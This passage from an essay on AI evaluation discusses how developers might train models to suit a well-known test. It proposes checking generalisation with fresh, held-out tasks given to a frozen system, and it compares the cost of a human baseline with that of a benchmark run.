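One objection is that developers will train for any test that becomes well known. Live Science reports that researchers have made similar complaints about Astra, saying its record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation (*OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Keeping the rules secret would not prevent this, because a company could invent its own countries and train a model on them, just as it could train one on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

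A good result would still mean something after such training, since a person who has lived in ten countries probably settles into the eleventh more quickly too. But the model may have learned only how that kind of simulated town works. To find out, an independent group could wait until the developer has handed over the frozen system, then write a different kind of task, such as running a post office under invented regulations. The developer couldn't have trained the system on those regulations. If the system saves 40% in the countries but nothing in the post office, its skill is narrow.

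With a commercial model, the testers can use each country only once, in case its rules leak. They also need a way to verify that the company is still running the system it froze. Each round would need new rules and new people to set the human standard. Paying a hundred people $150 a day for three days would cost $45,000, compared with about $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's run in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness.
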